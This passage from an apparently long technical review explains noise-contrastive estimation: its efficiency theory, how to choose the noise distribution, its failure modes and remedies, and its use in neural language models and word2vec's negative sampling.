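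This optimality assumes that the model is correct and the data are clean. Like maximum likelihood, the logistic loss puts no general limit on how far a small amount of contamination can shift the estimate. A loss based on squared ratios can limit this shift if the ratio of model to noise is bounded, but in a simulation by Uehara and colleagues, its errors on clean data were too large to fit on the same graph as those of the other losses.

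### The link with bridge sampling

The estimate of Z shows where the advantage comes from. Fix θ at its true value. Importance sampling then estimates Z as the average of φ/p_n over the noise and makes no use of the data. Bridge sampling uses both samples. It relies on the fact that, for any positive weighting function α,

Z = (average of φα over the noise) / (average of p_n α over the data).

Both averages are integrals of the same product, φ p_n α, but the lower one has an extra factor of 1/Z because the data distribution is φ/Z. Choosing α = 1/p_n makes the lower average equal to 1 and gives importance sampling, but φα can then become huge wherever the noise is rare.

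In noise-contrastive estimation, setting the derivative of J with respect to c to zero gives this same equation with

α = 1/(e^c φ + K p_n).

With this weighting, φα cannot exceed e^(−c), however rare the noise is. It also gives the smallest large-sample variance, which explains the equivalence with optimal bridge sampling described in Martino's review. Because c appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be found by iteration. The equivalence holds θ fixed, so it does not establish how accurate the estimate of θ is.

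### Getting closer to the bound

Uehara and colleagues propose a way to reduce the error without drawing more noise. They estimate the noise distribution's parameters from the noise sample, even though the user already knows them exactly, and use the estimated density in the classifier. They prove that this never increases the large-sample variance and generally lowers it.

The two-outcome example shows why. If 52% of the sampled noise points take the first value instead of the expected 50%, the classifier's odds that a point with that value is data are too low by a factor of 50/52. Multiplying these odds by the observed noise frequency of 0.52, instead of the true 0.5, cancels the error exactly. The estimate then equals the maximum likelihood estimate, even with K = 1. Exact cancellation requires a noise family that can vary in the same ways as the model, which is rarely available when the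 model cannot be normalised. In a test on another truncated three-dimensional Gaussian with K = 1, estimating the noise parameters still reduced the error.

In *A Unified Statistically Efficient Estimation Framework for Unnormalized Models*, Uehara, Kanamori and colleagues (2019) constructed estimators whose large-sample variance equals that of maximum likelihood. These estimators match density ratios, as noise-contrastive estimation does, but use a nonparametric estimate of the data density, which assumes no particular family of distributions. The method works for discrete and continuous data. Nonparametric density estimates lose accuracy quickly as the dimension grows, so the guarantee is probably most useful in low dimensions.

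Nagai and Yano (2026), in *A unified approach for estimation of unnormalized models via Stein operators*, asked more generally when an estimator attains the bound. A Stein operator for a distribution turns any suitable function into one whose average under that distribution is zero. Nagai and Yano showed that score matching, noise-contrastive estimation and several other methods each have such an operator. They then compared two sets of functions. The first contains the derivatives of ln p(x; θ) with respect to the parameters, and the second contains the functions that the operator turns into the negatives of those derivatives. The estimator is as efficient as maximum likelihood exactly when each function in either set is a weighted sum of functions in the other.

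For noise-contrastive estimation, the functions in the second set are the derivatives, shifted by constants and divided by P(u). The two sets therefore coincide when P(u) is the same for every u, as it is in the limit of large K. Nagai and Yano point out that this alone does not prove that the practical method is efficient, because their version computes the normaliser from θ instead of estimating it as a free parameter.

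### A model of natural images

Simulations with known answers involve small models. To show that the method could handle a large one, Gutmann and Hyvärinen fitted several models to 160,000 patches of wildlife photographs, each compressed to 160 numbers. They rescaled every patch to remove differences in brightness and contrast, which placed all the data on the surface of a sphere. They used uniform noise on the same sphere, with K = 10. Its density is constant, so the classifier's log-odds equal the model's log-density plus a constant.

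The main model had two layers and more than 50,000 parameters. The first layer computed 160 weighted sums of the inputs and squared them. The second layer computed several sums of these squares with non-negative weights, passed each sum through a smooth threshold function, and added the results to give ln p_m, up to the constant c. Gutmann and Hyvärinen trained the first layer alone before training both together.

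As in the 2009 study, the first layer learned detectors for short stripes or edges at particular positions and angles. Most second-layer weights shrank to zero, although the objective did not require it. The rest combined stripes of similar orientation at neighbouring positions, a pattern that resembles the complex cells of the visual cortex.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen then replaced the hand-picked threshold function with a flexible curve learned from the data. The learned curve gave high values to very small and very large totals and low values to those in between. On fresh patches, the objective J rose from −0.87 to −0.61. A classifier that ignored the image would score about −3.35 at K = 10. Keeping the old detectors and relearning only the curve gave −0.62, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new curve.

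Nobody knows the true density of natural images, so this experiment could rank models but not measure the error in their parameters. The ICA simulations would suggest a K of 80 to 160 for data with 160 dimensions, well above the 10 used here, though those simulations used a different model and different noise. The method also requires a formula for φ in terms of observed quantities, so it cannot be used for image models whose hidden variables cannot be integrated out.

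## Which noise should be used, and when does the method fail?

The choice of noise distribution can determine whether the method works with a realistic number of noise samples, although any distribution that covers the data would give the same accuracy with unlimited samples.

### Noise that resembles the data

In their 2012 article, Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommended noise that is easy to sample, has a formula for its log-density, and resembles the data in some respect, such as covariance. If the noise is very different from the data, a classifier can separate the two without learning much about the data. They suggested Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians, ICA distributions and uniform distributions, and advised drawing as many noise points as the computer can handle.

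They supported this advice with the case where the noise distribution equals the data distribution. For a normalised model, the variance is then 1 + 1/K times the optimum, or twice the optimum at K = 1 and 1.1 times at K = 10. Estimation works with this noise even though no classifier can tell it from the data better than chance. The classifier computes its odds from the model's density, so wherever that density is wrong, the odds are wrong too, and this lowers the objective J.

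Nobody can use p_d itself as the noise distribution in practice, because p_d is what they are trying to estimate. Omar Chehab, Alexandre Gramfort and Hyvärinen showed in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that p_d is generally not the ideal noise to aim for either.

The two-outcome example illustrates this. The data have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and the parameter of interest is ln *a*. If the noise takes the first value with probability r, then

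variance of ln *a* = (5.33 + 1/(K r(1 − r)))/T.

Suppose a binary variable equals 1 with probability 0.75, and we estimate its log-odds from T data points, using one noise sample per data point (K = 1). If the noise has the same distribution as the data (r = 0.75), the variance of the estimate is about 10.67/T for large T. If the noise takes each value half the time, the variance falls to about 9.33/T. The estimate depends on the classifier's odds at both values, and noise that matches the data puts too few samples at the rarer one.

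Chehab and colleagues derived a general formula for normalised models. For a model with one parameter, let g(u) be the derivative of the log-density with respect to that parameter. When K is very large, or the noise is already close to the data, the best noise density is proportional to

p_d(u) × |g(u)|.

In the two-outcome example, this product is 0.75 × 0.25 at one value and 0.25 × 0.75 at the other, so the best noise gives both values equal probability. For a zero-mean Gaussian with unknown variance, g is zero one standard deviation either side of the mean. A slight change in the variance leaves the density at those two points unchanged, so noise points there don't help estimate it, and the best noise density falls to zero at both. If the noise must itself be a zero-mean Gaussian and K = 1, its best variance is 3.84 times that of the data. For a Gaussian with unknown mean, the best Gaussian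 noise of the same variance is centred to one side of the data.

The best amount of noise also depends on its distribution. Suppose the total number of data and noise points is fixed. If the noise has the same distribution as the data, the variance is proportional to (K + 1)²/K, which is smallest at K = 1, when half the points are noise. For the other noise distributions that Chehab and colleagues tried, the best share of noise was generally below half. *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports that noise chosen by the formula also works well far from the limit of large K.

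These results are hard to apply directly, because the formula contains the unknown p_d, and sampling from the resulting density may require a Markov chain. The gain can also be small, as in the two-outcome example, where it is an eighth of the variance. Noise that resembles the data is therefore still a sensible target. A bad mismatch changes the variance far more. If the noise takes the two values with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, the variance at K = 1 rises to about 1,006/T.

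### When the noise is too easy to recognise

Suppose the data and the noise are both normally distributed with variance 1, and are sampled in equal numbers. The best possible classifier mislabels 16% of the points if the means are 2 apart, but only 0.003% if they are 8 apart. A point influences the fit in proportion to the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. At the centre of the data, this probability is about 0.12 when the means are 2 apart and about 10⁻¹⁴ when they are 8 apart, so almost no sample carries any information in the second case.

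With 1,000 data points, 1,000 noise points and means 8 apart, the two samples overlap in fewer than 1% of cases. When they do not overlap, a steeper classifier always fits the labels better, so if the mean and the normaliser are both free, the estimated mean grows without limit.

Noise-contrastive estimation can fail when the noise distribution is too different from the data distribution. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) calls this the density-chasm problem. It measures the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p_d/p_n) over the data, and reports that estimates usually became unreliable above about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For two bell curves with standard deviation 1, the divergence is 2 nats when their means are 2 apart and 32 nats when they are 8 apart. In high dimensions, it can easily reach hundreds of nats.

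To find the cause, Rhodes and colleagues compared a very narrow bell curve with a broad one, using 10,000 points from each. The model was correct, and because it had a single parameter, they could find the best fit by trying a grid of values. The estimate was still far from the truth, which means sampling error alone can cause the failure. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

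Even with unlimited data, the loss can be hard to optimise. *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) studies the two bell curves with exact averages in place of samples. The loss (−J, up to a constant factor) is convex here, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum, but the loss is almost flat around the true minimum. If R is the distance between the means, the curvature at the solution shrinks roughly like e^(−R²/8), while the curvature at the noise parameters, a natural starting point, grows like R². For R = 8 the loss is more than 10,000 times flatter at the solution than at the start, and for R = 12 it is hundreds of millions of times flatter.

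Gradient descent moves by a fixed multiple of the slope. A multiple small enough to be safe at the start is far too small near the solution, and Liu and colleagues proved that the number of steps grows exponentially with R². The number also grows exponentially for Newton's method, which uses the curvature as well as the slope, when it takes its standard step size. The proofs do not rule out faster convergence with better-chosen step sizes.

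Liu and colleagues found that a simple change, normalised gradient descent, solves this problem. It divides the gradient by its own length, so every step is equally long however flat the loss is. For the two bell curves, it takes on the order of R⁶/δ² steps to get within a distance δ of the solution. For other models, the guarantee depends on how much the curvature at the solution varies between directions, because normalising the gradient does not help if the loss is far flatter in one direction than in another.

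To control that variation, Liu and colleagues also replaced the logistic loss with

½ (average of √(p_n/p_m) over the data) + ½ (average of √(p_m/p_n) over the noise).

They called this version eNCE, and Ryu and colleagues later included it in their power family. For exponential families, eNCE with normalised steps is guaranteed to need a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the distance between the starting parameters and the true ones. In tests on one- and 16-dimensional Gaussians with 100 updates, normalised steps did much better than ordinary ones, and eNCE improved the results further. However, eNCE is numerically unstable when data and noise are far apart, because the square roots of the ratios have no upper limit. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients. With real samples, the few points in the region of overlap determine the direction of each step, and normalising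 cannot make that direction more accurate.

*Learning Unnormalized Statistical Models via Compositional Optimization* (Jiang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) uses maximum likelihood instead of a classifier. Its algorithm estimates Z with a running average of φ/p_n over noise samples, updated at every step. For the bell curves, the curvature of the log-likelihood is the same at every distance, so the flat region disappears. The noise still matters because it determines how much φ/p_n varies. When the model's mean is 8 away from the noise mean, the variance of this ratio is about e⁶⁴ times its squared average. In line with this, Jiang and colleagues found that the choice of noise strongly affected the quality of the images their models generated.

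### Matching the mean and covariance is not enough

A common choice of noise is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data, which follows the 2012 advice on covariance and avoids obvious mistakes such as centring the noise 8 standard deviations from the data. Even with this noise, the error can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2022) proved in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*.

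In their counterexample, the data have d independent coordinates, each with a density proportional to e^(−x⁴/σ⁴), where σ is chosen to make the variance 1. This density has one peak, like a Gaussian, but a flatter top and thinner tails. The noise is a standard Gaussian, which matches the data's mean and covariance. In one dimension the data density p_d and the noise density p_n are nearly the same. Their overlap, measured by the integral of √(p_d p_n), is 0.9905, compared with 1 for identical densities. For independent coordinates the overlaps multiply, so the total is about 0.39 in 100 dimensions and 0.00007 in 1,000. In high dimensions, a classifier can therefore combine the small differences across coordinates and become almost certain of every label.

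Lee and colleagues showed that when K = 1 and the sample size n is large, the mean squared error is at least of order e^(constant × d)/n. The bound applies to the best fit to the sample, so a better optimiser cannot avoid it. In simulations with 500 data points and 70 to 120 dimensions, the logarithm of the error rose almost linearly with d, consistent with the bound, even when 70% of the points were noise.

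This is compatible with the earlier ICA simulations, in which Gaussian noise with matching covariance worked well for up to 80 dimensions. Those simulations used a different data distribution, increased K in proportion to the dimension, and stopped at a size where a slowly growing exponential can still be small. The theorem shows that extrapolating from them is unsafe. Raising K helps, but to bring the variance close to its optimum, K has to exceed the typical value of p_d/p_n at a data point, which grows exponentially with d in the counterexample.

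### Noise made by disturbing the data

One repair is the conditional version of the method, which makes its noise by displacing the data points. Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, typically use Gaussian displacements with standard deviation ε in every direction. They make K copies of each point and pair each copy with its original. The classifier receives a pair (u₁, u₂) and has to decide which member is the original. If a displacement from u₁ to u₂ is as likely as one from u₂ to u₁, the probability that u₁ is the original is

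φ(u₁) / (φ(u₁) + φ(u₂)).

The density of the displacement cancels along with the normalizing constant Z, so the method doesn't require a formula for that density. The displaced copies stay close to the data even if the data occupy only a thin part of the space.

Ceylan and Gutmann tested this on five-dimensional data lying close to a sphere. A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the data puts most of its points inside the sphere, where there are hardly any data. With K = 10, conditional noise reduced the error in the model's precision parameter by about a factor of ten. But the original method was more accurate for ordinary Gaussian data with the same number of noise points, and the two were about equal for an ICA model. Conditional noise is thus most useful for data that a simple distribution cannot approximate well.

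The method never estimates Z, so it gives only relative probabilities. The user also has to choose ε. If ε is too large, the copies are easy to recognise, and if it is too small, the two members of a pair are almost equally probable under any model. Ceylan and Gutmann start with a small ε and increase it until the loss moves clearly away from 2 ln 2, its value when the copies are identical to the originals. Ryu and colleagues found that small displacements also make the estimate noisy unless there are many copies of each point.

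The third drawback is that with short displacements, the method compares only neighbouring points. If the data form two distant clusters, it can learn the shape of each cluster but almost nothing about each cluster's share of the data. Score matching, the limit of the exact objective for small displacements, has the same weakness. *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (Shetty, Mahajan and Seelamantula, 2026) extends this limit to data confined to a convex region, such as the positive numbers. In that setting, the size and shape of the neighbourhood from which the copies come determine how heavily the limiting objective weights errors in the slope at each point.

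### A chain of intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues keep the distant noise but divide the comparison into smaller ones. Let p₀ be the data distribution and p_m the noise, with intermediate distributions p₁, p₂ and so on between them. Then

p₀/p_m = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (p_{m−1}/p_m).

The intermediate densities cancel, so they need no formulas. All the method requires is samples, which come from mixing data and noise:

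1. Pair each data point x₀ at random with a noise point x_m.
2. For each step k, compute the mixture √(1 − α_k²) x₀ + α_k x_m, with α_k rising from 0 to 1. For discrete data, replace some coordinates of x₀ with those of x_m instead.
3. Train one classifier for each pair of neighbouring sets of points.
4. Multiply the estimated ratios, and multiply the result by the known noise density to get p_d.

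For the bell curves with means 8 apart, coefficients α_k of about 0.66, 0.87 and 0.97 produce intermediate curves whose means are 6, 4 and 2 from the noise mean, so neighbouring means are 2 apart. Four classifiers, each with a 16% error rate and plenty of informative samples, replace a single classifier that would misclassify 0.003% of points.

The idea resembles annealed importance sampling, a method for estimating normalising constants that also moves through intermediate distributions. That method usually starts from formulas for the intermediate densities and needs Markov chains to sample from them, whereas Rhodes and colleagues start from samples and learn the ratios. On the narrow and broad bell curves, the chain of classifiers recovered the ratio almost exactly from the same 10,000 points that had given a wrong estimate with a single classifier.

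Using a chain means training more classifiers and choosing the number and spacing of the steps, which Rhodes and colleagues did by grid search. To limit the computation, they let the classifiers share most of one neural network. The method also evaluates classifiers far from the points they were trained on. The last classifier in the bell-curve chain, for example, trains on points around 0 and 2, but computing the density of the data requires evaluating it around 8. The log-ratio in this example is a straight line, so it extends correctly, but a neural network may not extrapolate correctly. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this mismatch to be a problem in their experiments and suggested that sharing the network helped, though they had no proof.

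### Noise fitted to the data

Another way to get noise that resembles the data is to fit a simpler model first and draw the noise from it. *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* is a recent example. A copula describes how variables depend on one another, separately from their individual distributions. A vine copula builds this description from pairs of variables. To keep the fitting manageable, statisticians usually make the simplifying assumption, which can be wrong, that the dependence within a conditional pair does not change with the values of the conditioning variables.

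Kraus, Huk and Czado fit a simplified vine to the data and use it as the noise. The vine has a known density, is easy to sample, and resembles the data it was fitted to. It is also the model they want to improve. A small neural network learns to tell the data from samples of the vine, and K times its odds that a point is data gives the factor that corrects the vine's density at that point. If the simplified vine were already right, this factor would be 1 everywhere.

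They tried this on measurements of 4,177 abalones, a kind of shellfish, with K = 5. The classifier labelled 83.3% of the test points correctly, the same as if it had called everything noise. The average log-likelihood rose only from 10.19 to 10.27, and the uncorrected vine scored better on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. On 19,020 observations from a gamma-ray telescope, with K = 2, accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 66.7% for calling everything noise. The log-likelihood rose from 6.74 to 7.14, and the corrected model scored better on both criteria. The corrected density need not integrate to exactly one, so a small part of such a gain could come from an error in scale.

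This approach needs a reasonable model to start from. If there is none, the noise can come from a flexible model trained alongside the density model. Jiang and colleagues describe two such methods. Adversarial contrastive estimation, which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2018, draws its noise from a distribution trained to make the classifier's task harder. Flow contrastive estimation, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a normalising flow, a neural network that reversibly transforms simple random numbers so that its output is easy to sample and has a computable density. As the flow improves, its samples become more like the data, which makes the classification harder.

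Gao and colleagues found that updating the noise in this way made noise-contrastive estimation faster. Chehab and colleagues think this is because noise close to the data gives estimates with lower variance than a generic choice such as the best-matching Gaussian. The method requires extra computation, however, and according to Jiang and colleagues, the adversarial training is slow and complicated. A flow good enough to serve as ideal noise is also a good density model, which reduces the need for a second one.

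### The comparison with adversarial networks

When the noise is learned, the method closely resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN also trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell data from artificial samples. A second network, the generator, produces these samples, such as images, from random numbers. It trains against the discriminator, adjusting its samples so that the discriminator labels them as data.

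In both noise-contrastive estimation and GANs, the ideal classifier's odds are the data density divided by the density of the artificial samples. Noise-contrastive estimation fixes the density of the artificial samples in advance and learns a model of the data density. A GAN learns the whole ratio with one free-form network, the discriminator, and changes the distribution of the artificial samples with another, the generator.

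This difference determines what training produces. In noise-contrastive estimation, the classifier contains the finished density model. In a GAN, the generator usually has no density formula, so the data density can't be recovered by multiplying the discriminator's odds by a known density. If training succeeds completely, the generator's distribution equals the data distribution, and the odds are even everywhere, whatever the data look like. The discriminator then contains no information about the data. The generator is the useful product, but while it can create new samples, it cannot be used to calculate how probable a given image is. Adversarial training can also be unstable, and a generator may learn to produce only some of the kinds of examples in the data, which is called mode collapse.

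Flow contrastive estimation lies between noise-contrastive estimation and GANs. It learns both densities in the ratio, and because the flow's density has a formula, the classifier's odds still yield a density for the data. Like a GAN, it pushes the artificial samples towards the data distribution. That distribution is the right target for a generator, but not quite the best noise for estimating parameters. Chehab and colleagues suggest that updating the noise towards their optimal formula might speed up estimation and avoid the numerical difficulties of adversarial training.

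## What changed when the method was applied to words?

The models so far describe a single distribution, such as that of image patches, but a language model has to describe a separate distribution for every context c (the words before the one being predicted). It therefore has a partition function for each context. Researchers found that they could treat all the partition functions as equal to one, which removed what had looked like a serious obstacle to noise-contrastive estimation. Those who only wanted word vectors also dropped the noise probabilities.

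### The cost of a large vocabulary

A neural language model gives every word w in its vocabulary a score s(w, c), which measures how well the word fits the context. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(w|c) = exp(s(w, c)) / Z(c), where Z(c) = Σ exp(s(w′, c)) over all words w′.

For one observed word w, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

∇s(w, c) − Σ p(w′|c) ∇s(w′, c).

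The first term raises the score of the observed word, and the second lowers the score of every word in the vocabulary in proportion to its current probability. A score is typically the product of a context vector and a word vector, so with 10,000 words and vectors of 100 numbers, one prediction takes a million multiplications. The Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text, has 930,000 training words, so one pass through it takes almost 10¹² multiplications.

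One remedy was to arrange the vocabulary as a binary tree and predict a word through a series of two-way choices. For 10,000 words, about 14 choices are enough, but prediction quality depends heavily on the tree. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and Jean-Sébastien Senécal proposed keeping the softmax and estimating the second term of the gradient by importance sampling. The scores for a large vocabulary and their gradients can still take up most of the memory needed to train a speech recogniser, according to *Pruned CTC for Memory-Efficient Large-Vocabulary ASR Training* (2026).

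### Classifying words as data or noise

Mnih and Teh (2012), in *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, replaced the softmax with the binary objective during training. For each observed word, they drew K noise words from a distribution p_n. They usually chose the unigram distribution, which gives each word its overall frequency in the text and ignores the context. Write u(w, c) for the model's unnormalised probability, exp(s(w, c)), multiplied by a normalising parameter for that context if there is one. As in the original method, the classifier's probability that w is data is

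u(w, c) / (u(w, c) + K p_n(w)).

An observed word w and its noise words x₁, …, x_K contribute the following to the gradient for the parameters of s:

[K p_n(w) / (u(w, c) + K p_n(w))] ∇s(w, c) − Σ [u(xᵢ, c) / (u(xᵢ, c) + K p_n(xᵢ))] ∇s(xᵢ, c).

The sum has K terms, however large the vocabulary is. Each expression in square brackets is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, so it lies between 0 and 1.

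Suppose that a word follows some context 1% of the time, that it makes up 0.1% of all text, and that K = 5. In 1,000 occurrences of the context, the word appears about 10 times as data and about 5 times among the 5,000 noise words. If u is at its correct value of 0.01, each data appearance raises the score with weight 0.005/0.015 = 1/3, and each noise appearance lowers it with weight 2/3. The total increase, 10 × 1/3, equals the total decrease, 5 × 2/3, so the score doesn't change. As K grows, the average gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood.

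Importance sampling gives a sampled word the weight exp(s(w, c))/p_n(w), which has no upper limit. If a rare word with a frequency of 0.00001 has a probability of 0.5 in some context, its weight is 50,000 times Z(c). The method then divides all the weights by their sum, so this one word almost entirely determines the second term of the gradient. Mnih and Teh implemented Bengio and Senécal's algorithm and found that it diverged in every run but one, even when they let it adapt the number of samples and aimed for an effective sample size in the hundreds. In the run that did not diverge, the model and the noise were both unigram distributions.

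### Early results

Mnih and Teh compared the training methods on the Penn Treebank with a simple model that predicted each word from the two before it. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word. A model with a perplexity of 163 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 163 equally likely words. Maximum likelihood reached 163.5 after 21 hours of training. Noise-contrastive estimation took about 1.5 hours with unigram noise, whatever the value of K. The perplexities with each kind of noise were:

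| Noise distribution | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 25 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 192.5 | 172.6 | 163.1 | 159.1 |
| Uniform | 291.0 | 233.7 | 195.1 | 173.2 |

With 25 unigram noise words, the method matched maximum likelihood in a fourteenth of the time. The speedup was smaller than the factor of about 45 expected for a single update because training needed about twice as many passes through the data and the code was less optimised. The choice of noise distribution mattered most with few noise words. Uniform noise was almost 100 points worse than unigram noise with one noise word and 14 points worse with 100. This is expected, since the method becomes less sensitive to the noise distribution as the number of noise words grows. Training was stable even with one uniform noise word.

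The method also scaled to a larger problem. Mnih and Teh trained models on 47 million words of Project Gutenberg books, with a vocabulary of just under 80,000 words. Each model took one to two days to train on a single processor core. The models were then tested on 1,040 sentences, each with one missing word and five candidates to replace it. The best model chose correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 49% for the best earlier system and over 90% for people.

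Baltescu and Blunsom (2014), in *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation*, tested the method at a larger scale, with two billion words and a vocabulary of about 100,000. Training with noise-contrastive estimation took 1.2 days and reached a perplexity of 115.1, while maximum likelihood took 9.1 days and reached 116.6. Both models first predicted a class of words and then a word within the class, because maximum likelihood would otherwise have been too slow to compare.

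These results left open whether the method was as good as a full softmax when there was enough computing power to use either. Liza and Grzes (2017), in *Improving Language Modelling with Noise Contrastive Estimation*, report that many researchers considered it inferior. They argued that earlier work had tuned it badly, and found that it needed smaller initial weights than usual and was more sensitive than the softmax to how long the learning rate stayed high. With both adjusted, a large recurrent network, which processes text word by word and carries information forward from earlier words, reached a perplexity of 70.0 on the Penn Treebank, compared with a published 78.4 for a softmax network of the same design. However, Liza and Grzes represented words by vectors trained on Wikipedia, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

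### Fixing every normaliser at one

In the original method, the normaliser is one extra parameter. A language model needs a normaliser for each context, and with a vocabulary of 10,000 there are 100 million possible two-word contexts. Mnih and Teh at first learned a separate parameter for each context in the training text and stored them in a lookup table. To their surprise, fixing every normaliser at 1 gave models that were just as good. They suggested that a network with so many parameters can easily make its outputs sum to about one in every context, as the objective encourages.

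They normalised the probabilities explicitly before measuring perplexity, so their results showed that fixing the normalisers did not harm training, but not that the outputs summed to one. Goldberger and Melamud (2018) examined the sums directly in *Self-Normalization Properties of Language Modeling*. They first proved that a model whose scores are close to the true log-probabilities must be nearly normalised, because the true probabilities sum to one. For example, if every score is within 0.1 of its true value, the sum Z(c) lies between 0.90 and 1.11. The theorem assumes a close fit, so it does not guarantee that training will produce a nearly normalised model.

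They then trained recurrent networks on the Penn Treebank with K = 100 and computed ln Z(c) in each context. In the largest model, ln Z(c) averaged −0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The same network trained with an ordinary softmax had almost the same perplexity (87.3 against 87.4), but its ln Z(c) averaged 4.36, with a standard deviation of 2.31. Adding a constant to all the scores in a context leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the softmax objective does not push Z(c) towards one.

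Larger models were less well normalised, which was a less expected result. As the network grew from 30 units to 650, its perplexity fell from 267.6 to 87.4, but the standard deviation of ln Z rose from 0.11 to 0.37, so Z typically differed from its usual value by a factor of up to about 1.45. Adding a penalty on (ln Z)² to the softmax objective reduced the standard deviation to 0.18 and gave a perplexity of 86.3, but required computing Z throughout training. Both methods can therefore produce a self-normalised model, meaning one whose partition function is nearly the same in every context, but training with noise-contrastive estimation takes less computation.

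Fixing the normalisers also requires a suitable starting point. Later implementations gave each word an initial bias of −ln V, where V is the vocabulary size, so that each word's probability began at about 1/V and the probabilities summed to about one. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (Melamud, Dagan and Goldberger, 2017) notes that some developers reported that training did not produce a meaningful model without such adjustments. Another group got its best results by fixing ln Z at 9 instead of 0.

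The remaining errors matter more in some uses than in others. Baltescu and Blunsom tested unnormalised models in French-to-English translation, using BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. When the neural model supplemented a conventional model based on counts of word sequences, skipping normalisation barely changed the score (33.89 against 33.87). When the neural model was used alone, the unnormalised version scored 30.98 and the class-based, normalised version 31.55. The unnormalised version took 3.3 seconds per sentence instead of 42.

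A softmax makes the probabilities of all possible next words sum to one, so when several words are equally good, they share that total and each may look doubtful. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) addresses this by adding a small module to a trained language model to estimate the quality of its output. The module scores each word separately and is trained on the correct word and a few sampled negatives.

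### From language models to word vectors

A language model learns a vector for each word as a by-product, and words used in similar ways get similar vectors. In 2013, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu made these vectors the goal in *Learning word embeddings efficiently with noise-contrastive estimation*. Since they no longer needed a useful language model, they could change the prediction task. One of their models reversed it and predicted the surrounding words from the middle word. They still used noise-contrastive estimation with the normalisers fixed at one, so the classifier's log-odds were s(w, c) − ln(K p_n(w)).

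They tested the vectors on analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?" The standard method subtracts the vector for Germany from the vector for Berlin, adds the vector for France, and looks for the word whose vector is nearest to the result. The reversed model with K = 1 reached 35.9% accuracy after 3.1 hours of training on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. Their implementation of skip-gram, a similar model that used a tree over the vocabulary, reached 32.6% after 12.3 hours. With K = 10, the reversed model took about as long as skip-gram and reached 42.2%.

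Mnih and Kavukcuoglu first lowered the learning rate whenever perplexity stopped improving, as Mnih and Teh had done. This produced low perplexities but poor word vectors, which they attributed to too little training, so they switched to a different learning-rate schedule.

Skip-gram was the work of Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google, who released it in the software package word2vec. It predicts the words near a given word, so the context c is now a single word, and the score is the product of two vectors, one for w and one for c. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, looked for a simpler replacement for the tree. They noted that noise-contrastive estimation approximately maximises the softmax likelihood, but that this did not matter to them as long as the vectors were good. They therefore simplified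 the objective to

ln σ(s(w, c)) + Σ ln σ(−s(xᵢ, c)),

where σ is the logistic function and x₁, …, x_K are the noise words. They called this negative sampling. It still draws words from a noise distribution, but the probabilities of those words no longer appear in the formula.

Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 negatives for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. To get the noise distribution, they raised each word's frequency to the power 3/4 and rescaled the results to sum to one. A word 100 times as common as another is then drawn only about 32 times as often. This distribution worked better than unigram or uniform noise for both negative sampling and noise-contrastive estimation on every task they tried. They did not derive the exponent from theory.

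Negative sampling is less principled than noise-contrastive estimation, but it did at least as well on analogy questions. After 38 minutes of training for each method on a billion words of news, with five noise words, negative sampling scored 59% and noise-contrastive estimation scored 53%. Most of the difference came from questions about meaning, such as capitals and countries (54% against 45%). The scores on grammar questions were 63% and 60%.

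### What the missing noise probabilities change

Dyer (2014), in *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling*, set out the difference by comparing the classifiers' probabilities that a word is data. With u(w, c) = exp(s(w, c)) and the normalisers fixed at one, they are:

| | Probability that w is data | Log-odds | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-contrastive estimation | u(w, c) / (u(w, c) + K p_n(w)) | s(w, c) − ln(K p_n(w)) | ln p(w\|c) |
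| Negative sampling | u(w, c) / (u(w, c) + 1) | s(w, c) | ln [p(w\|c) / (K p_n(w))] |

Negative sampling replaces the K p_n(w) in noise-contrastive estimation with 1. Both methods use the same samples, so the true odds are the same and the scores have to differ.

In the earlier example, p(w|c) = 0.01, p(w) = 0.001 under the unigram noise distribution, and K = 5. The word appears twice as often as data than as noise, so the correct odds that an occurrence is data are 2, a probability of 2/3. Noise-contrastive estimation reaches these odds when exp(s)/0.005 = 2, which gives s = ln 0.01 = −4.61. Negative sampling reaches them when exp(s) = 2, which gives s = ln 2 = 0.69. The first score is the logarithm of the word's probability in this context, while the second is the logarithm of that probability divided by Kp(w) = 0.005, the word's expected count among the five noise samples.

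The two scores can rank words differently. Suppose a common word makes up 5% of all text and also 5% of the words in this context. Noise-contrastive estimation gives it a score of ln 0.05 = −3.00, which correctly makes it five times as probable as the first word. Negative sampling gives it ln(0.05/0.25) = −1.61, so its exp(s) is a tenth of the first word's. This ranking is wrong for predicting the next word but useful for describing meaning, because a word that is equally common everywhere gives little information about its neighbours.

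### Scores as pointwise mutual information

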